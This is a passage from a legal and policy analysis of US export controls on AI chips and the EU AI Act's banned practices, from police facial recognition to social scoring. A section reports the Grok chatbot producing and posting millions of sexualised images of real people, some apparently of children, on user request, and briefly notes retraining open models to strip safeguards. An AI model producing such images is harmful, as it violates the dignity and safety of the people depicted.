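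The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three unconnected sites with 700 H200s each would apparently stay under the limit, although one customer could rent all 2,100 chips. Spreading a single training run over these sites would be difficult, and connecting them might make them "linked". But the customer could run separate experiments, or run a finished model for users in different places, without connecting the sites.

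It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. The Bureau's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others for "companies". A site could house a dozen Chinese tenants that each stay just below the limit if they are counted separately, but a few small tenants could bring the whole site under the rule if their use is combined. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that the industry comment on how use is counted.

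### Who counts as a Chinese company

The rule applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rule therefore covers a subsidiary in Singapore if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

A headquarters is easier to check than the nationality of every shareholder, but companies can move it. Manus, which makes AI agents and began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A large Chinese stake also does not by itself meet the headquarters test, so a company with a Chinese minority owner can fall outside the definition. When Indosat merged with a rival in 2022, Ooredoo of Qatar took 50.1% of the holding company that controls Indosat, and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong took 49.9%. However, the Bureau expects data centres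 and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, which may reveal some disguised parent companies.

The definition is also over-inclusive, because it covers Chinese companies with no military connections as well as defence contractors. The Bureau partly addressed this by exempting "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on social media, which it considers less of a threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a data-centre operator may not be able to tell which its customer is doing, so the exemption could be hard to enforce.

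The Bureau now also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The arguments about thresholds and linked sites therefore matter less for a deal like the one in Jakarta, because Indosat's supplier would need a licence anyway.

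Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to later shipments, perhaps because it is hard to identify a new export when an existing customer keeps using the same chip. Morrison Foerster call some of the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion.

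### The expected effect on Moonshot

Just before the rule appeared, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described this as exploiting a loophole. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

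The deal was probably far above the threshold. Renting a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index that The Business Times quotes. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year. Even over three years, it would rent about 740, more than twice the number of B200s that the rule allows without a licence.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule leaves room for licences and smaller rentals, so the loss may not be total, but the forecast still suggests that Moonshot depended heavily on renting abroad.

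The same report shows why the rule's effect will be difficult to isolate. Z.AI, a Chinese competitor, had already fallen behind schedule on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new limits on computing could delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

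### Supercomputers and subsidiaries

Export controls on China also depend on the definition of a "supercomputer". Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to supply many items, including chips below the TPP limits, if they know the items will go into a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. An H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,550 of them within that space would qualify. This helps explain why the US government mentioned supercomputers when it restricted the H20 in April 2025.

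The volume condition is presumably meant to distinguish a single powerful machine from equipment scattered around a large site. But a designer can reduce the computing power in any given space by placing the racks farther apart, which requires longer cables and a larger building. The definition also doesn't count 16-bit and shorter arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in training AI.

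Ownership raises a similar problem for the Entity List, which for years generally covered only the companies it named. A listed company could trade through an unlisted subsidiary, although the connection was a warning sign to sellers. The Bureau's "Affiliates Rule" of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own 50% or more of, directly or indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) notes that the stakes of several listed owners count together, so holdings of 30% and 25% would bring a subsidiary under the rule. The rule would not have covered Aivres, whatever the size of Inspur's stake, because Aivres is an American company.

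The rule lasted six weeks. The Bureau suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, after trade talks between President Trump and President Xi in which China agreed to suspend new restrictions on rare earths, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). During that year, a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries were again outside the automatic restriction, without them or their owners needing to redesign anything.

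### Plain evasion

Renting computing power abroad did not require anyone to conceal the customer, but restricted chips normally reach China only if somebody sends them there without the required licence. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

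The Chinese technology company Huawei is a clearer example. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and since 2020 TSMC has needed a licence to make advanced chips for it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. By then TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later cited government officials who believed that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies through other companies.

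The rules already covered dies for Huawei, and the transactions went through because TSMC's records named a different customer, so a narrower or broader definition would have made little difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which since January 2025 has required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless specified evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

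## Real-time facial recognition by police in the EU

US export controls rely mostly on numerical thresholds, but the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police has none. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits law enforcement from using "real-time" remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidance on interpreting it, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

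A use that lacks any one element falls outside the ban, though other uses of RBI are generally high-risk.

### The elements of the ban

The ban covers the use of a system but not its sale, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices*. Installing a system is also lawful. In one of the Commission's examples, police install cameras capable of facial recognition at a city's main railway station. They must follow the rules for high-risk systems, but they need no authorisation under the Act to install the cameras. They do need authorisation when they learn that a terrorist is about to arrive by train and want to search for him live. A city can therefore have a complete network in place, and whether the ban applies depends on how police use it on a given day.

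Biometric identification means automatically establishing who somebody is from features such as the face, gait, voice or typing rhythm. A camera that compares passing faces with a police watchlist identifies people. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph only verifies a claimed identity, so it falls outside the definition.

The Commission calls a reference database "indispensable" for identification, but it also says that software for following people, for example to see which way a suspect runs, can count as identification. These statements are hard to reconcile when the software follows an unknown person from camera to camera without checking a database.

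France passed a law in May 2023, ahead of the 2024 Olympics, that let security services test AI video analysis at large events to flag things such as an abandoned bag or a crowd surge. The law barred the software from using biometric data or facial recognition. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, objected that software cannot detect suspicious behaviour without analysing people's bodies. Even if that is right, analysing a person's body is different from identifying the person, and software that only reports a crowd surge appears to be outside the EU ban.

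Identification is "remote" if it works without people's active involvement, typically at a distance. People are actively involved only if they consciously step in front of a camera set up for them to take part, so a sign telling passers-by about the cameras is not enough. Surveillance cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are therefore remote, but a ticket gate that passengers approach to pay with their faces is not. Police body cameras also count as remote when officers film a demonstration of hundreds of people without targeting anyone in particular.

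A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or what the conditions of entry are. A concert hall qualifies even if visitors must buy a ticket, but a factory that employees enter with a badge normally does not. An airport's halls are publicly accessible, but its passport control is not. Online spaces such as social media do not qualify because they are not physical.

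Law enforcement means preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting criminal offences, or carrying out criminal penalties, including protecting the public from security threats. The ban applies to police and anyone acting on their behalf. It covers a sports federation that provides security at a match under police instructions, but not a bank that looks for fraudsters for its own purposes.

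Limiting the ban to law enforcement can have odd results. In some EU countries, police search for a vulnerable missing person under an administrative procedure when no crime is suspected. According to the European Commission, such a search is not law enforcement, so police can use live identification without meeting the conditions of the ban's exception for missing persons. General data protection law applies instead.

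### "Without a significant delay"

A system works in real time if it captures, compares and identifies faces "without a significant delay". In the guidelines' example, a system that screens all visitors as they arrive at a concert works in real time. If the system only films the visitors, and police run the identification software after the concert because of an incident, that is "post" identification.

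The Act does not define how long a delay must be to count as significant, and the Commission says that authorities must decide case by case. As a general guide, the Commission considers a delay significant "at least" once the person has probably left the place where their biometric data was captured.

A limit in minutes would be clearer but easy to evade. If the limit were five minutes, a police force could hold every image for six and then match it automatically, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just under a published speed limit. The Act's definition of real-time identification expressly includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". The hardware is little help in drawing the line because, as the Commission notes, the same devices increasingly do both real-time and later identification.

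The Commission's marker also fits the purpose of the ban better than a fixed time limit would. According to the Act's preamble, live identification is especially risky because it has an immediate effect and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result. That danger is greatest while officers can still walk up to the person. A half-hour delay would be significant for a commuter who crosses a ticket hall in one minute, but probably not for a concertgoer who stays for three hours.

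Like any standard, this one leaves some uncertainty. The words "at least" leave open whether a delay can be significant while the person is still there. It is also unclear what counts as "the place" when a crowd moves. A protester may have left the street corner where a camera filmed her but still be in the march, where police can easily find her.

The ban can also cover still photographs. Under the guidelines, it may apply if an officer secretly photographs somebody with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate database search, depending on the circumstances.

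### One camera network, four uses

Suppose a shopping centre has cameras with face-matching software. The centre is open to the public, so how the Act treats each use depends on the remaining elements.

| Use | Remote identification? | Real time? | Law enforcement? | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police compare shoppers with a watchlist as they walk past | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned, unless an exception applies |
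| Police search the recording the next day for a suspected thief | Yes | No | Yes | High-risk |
| A shop compares customers live with its own list of barred people | Yes | Yes | No | High-risk |
| A cleaner looks into a camera that compares her face with the photograph on her pass | No | Yes | No | Outside both categories |

The shop's search may still be illegal under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless one of its own exceptions applies. If the shop searches for someone on police instructions, it is acting on behalf of the police, and its search becomes law enforcement.

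The Act's rules for police are much stricter for real-time identification than for post identification. The guidelines give the example of officers who identify a shoplifter by comparing live images with criminal databases. The Act bans this because shoplifting is not serious enough for any exception. If the officers instead searched the recording the next day, that would be post identification, which the Act allows for any criminal offence.

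Under Article 26(10), police who use post identification to search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime must obtain authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption appears to cover the very common task of identifying an unknown face in a recording of a crime.

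When a search needs no authorisation, the Act still bars police from identifying people after the fact in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or the search for a particular missing person. Police also may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone.

### The exceptions and their safeguards

Police may use live identification for three purposes, and only where it is strictly necessary:

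- **Victims and missing people.** Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- **Threats.** They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
- **Suspects.** They may locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

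The European Commission uses a city festival to show how narrow the last purpose is. Police place cameras at the entrances and compare every face with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking is on the list of crimes, but only some sexual offences are. The larger problem is that police are scanning the whole crowd in the hope of finding someone wanted. If they instead have a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to believe he will attend, the exception may cover the search.

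The cameras still scan everybody's face in that case, but the reason for the search changes, and so does the list the software checks the faces against. Under the Act, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", though the Commission accepts that they need not always know the person's name. For instance, if police expect an attack by a known terrorist group, they can search for its members without knowing which of them will carry it out.

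Before using a system in this way, a police force must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in urgent cases it can register the system afterwards. It must also limit the search to a set period and area, and the area should not normally be an entire city.

The judge or authority that approves each use must be independent, and the Commission suggests that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation would not qualify. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Police must report each use to the national market surveillance and data protection authorities. Normally, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

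These exceptions apply only in countries whose national law allows them. Each EU country decides whether to permit live identification for all three purposes, some of them or none, and its law must set out detailed rules for authorisation and supervision. In a country without such a law, the ban applies in full, and police may not use live identification even to find a kidnapped child.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

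On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed amendments that effectively banned Budapest Pride and other LGBTQ demonstrations and extended police use of facial recognition. The amendments passed within 24 hours and without public debate, according to *Legal analysis* by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. They prohibited assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality in breach of the country's child protection law, and made attending one an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine.

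Before 15 April 2025, police could use facial recognition only for infractions that could lead to detention. From that date, they could use it for any infraction, including jaywalking.

The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the matching system. Its database contains biometric templates (mathematical descriptions of faces) made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the standard procedure, police send the institute an image, and two experts must independently agree on a match. A faster procedure for infractions lets police connect to the system directly and submit a still image. The software returns codes for the five closest matches, and officers retrieve the photographs and decide which one, if any, shows the suspect.

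EDRi argues that this amounts to real-time identification. As it understands Hungarian law, officers can open infraction proceedings on the spot, without waiting for the demonstration to end, and can already be connected to the system during it. They could take a still from their own video of the march and soon get five possible matches, while the person is still marching. EDRi adds that the prospect of being identified discourages people from attending, which is one of the harms the EU ban is meant to prevent.

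There are reasonable arguments that the system performs post rather than real-time identification. It analyses single images that somebody has chosen to submit, and does not scan a crowd continuously. The Act's preamble describes post identification as using material "generated before the use of the system", which fits a still from a video. Taken literally, however, that description covers every image, since a camera always captures a face before software compares it. The Commission's example of the officer with a phone also shows that submitting a single picture can count as real-time identification.

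A better objection is that Article 5(1)(h) bans a use, while much of EDRi's case concerns what the Hungarian law permits and what the system can do. The same law and system also allow police to identify marchers a week later, which would not be real-time use. EDRi had to infer from legislation how police would probably use the system, and it filed a freedom of information request to check its assumptions. Its argument is therefore strong against matching faces during a march, but weaker as a claim that the law breached the ban from the day it took effect.

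The parties could also dispute whether fining marchers is "law enforcement", because the Act's definition refers to criminal offences and Hungary classifies attendance as an infraction. EDRi replies that European courts look at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its national label, and have treated minor offences connected with assemblies as criminal. It also points to Hungary's data protection law, which counts infraction proceedings as law enforcement. (EDRi goes too far when it says that this law treats them as criminal proceedings, since the passage it quotes lists the two separately.)

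Its most practical point is that footage showing the organisers of a banned assembly will also show ordinary marchers. Organising such an assembly is a crime in Hungary, with a sentence of up to one year. If the ban on live identification did not cover infractions, police could use an infraction as a reason to scan everyone. People suspected of minor offences would then have less protection than people suspected of many crimes.

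If both elements are met, no exception would apply to the police. Attending or organising a banned march is not among the 16 types of crime, and the one-year prison sentence is well below the four years required.

### The Commission's response and later events

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the Act would depend on whether police used the software in real time or after the event. This was correct, but it didn't settle the dispute, which was about which of the two the Hungarian procedure was. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, told Euronews that using facial recognition at the march would clearly breach the GDPR either way.

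By May 2025 the Commission was examining Hungary's plan, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Civil-society groups urged it to open infringement proceedings, through which it can take a member state to court, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. They feared other governments would copy Hungary if the Commission did nothing, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*. The website TrueQueer quoted the Commission as saying it was "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities".

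In its guidelines, the Commission expected the Act's milder rules, those on high-risk systems, to apply from August 2026. If Hungarian police had identified marchers from recordings in the summer of 2025, the Act's conditions for doing so would not yet have applied.

The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite the police ban, and in July police said they would not take action against attendees. The people most likely to challenge the use of facial recognition in court therefore had no fines to contest.

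The ban on Pride then lost its legal basis for reasons unrelated to the AI Act. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found that the child protection law's restriction on content about homosexuality violated EU law, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). A new government under Péter Magyar took office in May, and police accepted that year's march, held on 27 June.

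HVG reported nine days before the march that the assembly ban and the wider power to use facial recognition were both still in force. Six civil-society organisations asked the government to repeal the ban and restore the earlier limits on facial recognition. They also wanted a public consultation on how serious an offence must be before police may use the technology.

On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the child protection law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*). Changing that law does not by itself end the use of facial recognition for minor offences, because that power comes from the separate acts on infractions and facial image analysis, which apply to jaywalkers as well as marchers.

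## Qualifying words in the EU's other banned practices

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans seven other practices in points (a) to (g) of Article 5(1). These bans apply to companies and public bodies as well as the police. Each ban applies only when several conditions are all met, and its scope usually depends on one or two words. In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, because none of the original eight clearly covered these systems.

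### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two grounds for the ban: people express emotions too differently for such systems to be reliable, and workers and students have less power than the employers and schools that would use them. Only the second ground explains why the ban is limited to work and education, since the systems would also be unreliable when used on shoppers.

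The imbalance of power also explains how the European Commission's guidelines treat call centres. A call centre may not analyse its employees' voices to track anger, but it may analyse its customers' voices, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. The ban's wording does not clearly require this distinction, because it refers to "a natural person", which includes customers. But customers can hang up, while employees depend on the company for a salary. A manager could apparently still rank staff by how angry their callers become, because this does not involve inferring an employee's own emotions.

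The ban's text does not mention biometric data either, but the Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from such data, so that it matches the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system". On this reading, the ban covers software that infers an employee's frustration from her typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the text of her emails. A call centre might be able to avoid the ban by transcribing its employees' calls and analysing only the words, though a court could reject the Commission's reading.

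The ban does not cover pain and fatigue because the preamble classes them as physical states rather than emotions, so a system may warn a tired pilot or driver. A system may also detect that somebody is smiling, but it may not conclude that she is happy. The Commission added that an employer cannot escape the ban by calling anger an "attitude".

The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapeutic use of certified medical devices, so a system that looks for burnout among office workers remains banned. Safety covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. For example, an employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals but may not use the results to judge that person's performance.

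The guidelines also add an exception that is not in the Act. Employers may use emotion recognition for training if the results never reach the human resources department and do not affect the working relationship. The condition is sensible but would be hard for an outsider to check.

### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

Article 5(1)(d) bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of characteristics include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban would cover a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status.

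Read literally, the ban would no longer apply if the police added one objective fact to the list. The European Commission anticipated this and wrote that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The police are safest in the case that the Act expressly excludes from the ban, where software supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Normally this means that officers have a reasonable suspicion before they consult the software.

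One of the Commission's examples closely resembles ProKid, a system that Dutch police used to score children's risk of offending. The system in the example rates children partly by the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends, and the Commission considers it likely to be banned. Suppose the police also record that one boy was caught shoplifting. This is a verifiable fact about a crime, but it is hardly substantial if his score still depends mainly on his brother's record. If the shoplifting accounts for most of the score, it is less clear whether the ban applies.

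OxRec, which the Dutch probation service has used to estimate the risk of violent reoffending, is a harder case. It combines a person's criminal record with characteristics such as age, employment and neighbourhood. A conviction is a substantial and verifiable fact, so OxRec is probably not based "solely" on profiling. But if two men have identical records, any difference between their scores must come from their personal characteristics. The word "solely" applies to all the inputs together, so the ban does not prevent this.

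The ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. For instance, the Dutch police's Criminality Awareness System forecasts where crimes are likely to happen rather than who will commit them. Systems that police use for individual predictions outside the ban generally count as high-risk.

### Face databases and Clearview AI

Article 5(1)(e) bans supplying or using AI to build or enlarge facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures of faces from websites or surveillance cameras. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches mainly to police, is the obvious test case. The Dutch data protection authority, which fined Clearview in 2024, put the size of the company's database at more than 30 billion photographs.

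The European Commission describes a company that works almost exactly like Clearview, without naming it. The company's software searches social media for pictures containing faces and stores them with their web addresses. It then converts each face into a mathematical representation, and when a customer uploads a photograph, the system looks for a match. The scraping is untargeted because it doesn't focus on particular people. It still counts as untargeted if the company collects one group after another and ends up with the same database, or if it respects websites' requests not to be scraped.

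Searching the internet for matches to a single photograph is targeted, and the Commission doubts that the results would form a database. A Clearview customer also uploads a single photograph, but the company has already collected the photographs of other people that it searches for a match.

So "untargeted" gives Clearview little protection, but other parts of the ban may give it more:

- The ban covers creating or expanding a database. If a company stopped adding scraped faces before February 2025, only data protection law would govern what it already held.
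- An AI system must be involved in the scraping. A simple program that downloads every picture on a site, without detecting faces, might not qualify.
- The Act generally reaches a foreign company only if it supplies its system in the EU or if somebody uses the output there. Clearview has said that it has no customers in the EU.

The ban also depends on the purpose of the database. A company may gather millions of faces to train a model that generates images of fictitious people, because nobody uses that collection to recognise anyone. The ban does not cover scraping voices, even though a voice can identify a person.

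Article 5(1)(g) prohibits AI systems that sort individuals by using their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits age and gender, so an advertising screen may estimate a viewer's age or gender to choose which adverts to show. The Commission reads the ban as excluding systems that classify people by their headscarves or crosses, because clothing is not biometric data, although these items may reveal religion more reliably than a face would. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

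### Manipulation that ends in significant harm

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has the longest chain of conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
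4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

If a shop's chatbot rushes a customer into paying €40 for headphones by falsely telling her that only one pair is left, the first four conditions are probably met. But €40 is unlikely to count as significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't apply, though the chatbot may still break consumer law. If a similar lie persuades her to put her savings into a worthless investment, the ban probably does apply. It is less clear whether it applies when a million customers each lose €40, because the Act refers to harm to a "group of persons" but doesn't specify whether many small losses add up to significant harm.

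The third condition covers distorting behaviour in effect, even without intent, which makes it easier to prove. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission calls influence "lawful persuasion" when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

Article 5(1)(b) follows the same pattern for systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique.

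### Social scoring and Rotterdam's welfare algorithm

Article 5(1)(c) bans systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

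Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning system to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and published an analysis with WIRED in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of the recipients. People with high scores could face an investigation into their finances and private lives.

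Rotterdam stopped using the system before the Act existed, but a city that introduced it today would have a serious legal problem. The system classified people by personal characteristics, and an investigation is unfavourable treatment. The "unrelated context" test might not apply, because much of the data came from the welfare office's own files and the city used the data to check welfare claims. The case under the second test is much stronger, because it is hard to justify investigating a woman for speaking poor Dutch or having children. The city could reply that preventing fraud is legitimate and that it has to choose somehow whom to check, but that argument would be more convincing for inputs such as undeclared income.

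The European Commission gives a similar example of a tax authority that uses double nationality, place of birth and number of children to select people for investigation. It considers this both banned crime prediction and banned social scoring, partly because the data comes from unrelated contexts. According to the news site ThePrint, the social scoring ban covers welfare agencies that score people using unrelated data such as origin and race. An ordinary lender that assesses an applicant's income and debts should generally fall outside it, if the lender uses relevant information and treats the applicant proportionately.

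### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many replied to a woman's picture by asking Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes, and Grok posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying users, then announced limits on editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes.

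The harm from Grok's images was plain, but the original bans described other conduct, such as scraping faces into a recognition database or inferring people's sexual orientation. The closest were the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that neither covers such images, because the systems do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour.

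The gap was visible before January. For the same report, its first review of the bans, the Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The bans did not clearly cover some of these, including sexual deepfakes. Even so, most member states at a consultation meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and the Commission's proposal to amend the Act, published that November, left the bans unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how several political groups in the European Parliament and several governments then pushed for additions.

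### The ban on intimate images

The result was *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026. It added two points to Article 5(1), which have applied since 2 December 2026. Both cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

Point (ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. It excludes cases in which national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as police investigations or testing whether a system complies with the ban.

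Almost any image generator could produce such material, so an added paragraph limits providers' liability to two cases. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the material. In the second, the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system professionally, is liable only for using it *for the purpose of* making the material, so accidental results do not count.

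If the ban considered only an app's stated purpose, the maker of a "nudify" app could rely on a declaration that the app was only for pictures of oneself. The maker also has to consider what users will foreseeably do. The regulation's preamble adds that an app intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

Grok as it worked in early January would probably have met most of the second set of conditions when it produced nudity. Users needed only a short written request, and many got similar results. A dispute would then be about the safeguards. Under the preamble, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because this is a standard, a provider cannot calculate in advance exactly how much filtering is enough.

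The words "intimate parts" make the ban narrower than the events of January might suggest. The preamble lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these.

| Altered picture of an identifiable adult, made without consent | Within point (ba)? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude made from a clothed photograph | Yes |
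| Realistic picture in an opaque bikini that covers all the listed parts | No |
| Realistic picture in a transparent bikini | Yes, if it reveals those parts |
| Nude drawn as a cartoon | No |
| Existing nude photograph made brighter | No |
| Existing topless photograph made fully nude | Yes |

Many of the pictures that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million included people in swimwear, so the new ban would certainly have covered fewer pictures, perhaps far fewer. Point (bb) relies on a 2011 definition that centres on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so it may also miss some of the pictures of children in swimwear.

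The ban also omits people who typed the requests for personal use, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home therefore does not breach Article 5, though criminal law may apply to him and the ban may apply to the company that supplied the tool. If he downloads an open model and has to retrain it to remove its safeguards, the company may also fall outside the ban, because the retraining is arguably a significant technical modification. The ban also does not cover passing on material that somebody else made.

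The rules may also hinder safety testing, because the exception for testing appears only in point (bb). Safety researchers who want to check whether a released system will undress adults may need photographs of people who have agreed to be shown that way.

### Whether the qualifiers hollow out the bans

Digital-rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now campaigned for much broader bans and argue that the qualifiers exempt many of the uses that matter most. The emotion ban, for example, does not cover police interviews or border checks, where people have even less power to refuse than employees do. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic study of Article 5, also calls the article's restrictive scope limited.

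Defenders of the wording reply that broader bans would prohibit useful systems. Without the medical exception, an employer could not provide a tool that helps an autistic employee read colleagues' expressions. Without the word "untargeted", investigators could not search the web for pictures of a trafficking victim. Defenders add that a practice outside Article 5 may still be unlawful. The GDPR still applies, and the Act classifies many of the systems that the bans do not cover as high-risk.

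The reply is convincing about the need for some qualifiers, but less so about the protection that remains. The European Commission declined to widen the emotion ban because it had no empirical evidence that high-risk duties were insufficient. Such evidence could hardly have existed, because those duties had not begun to apply, and the same regulation that banned intimate images postponed them further.

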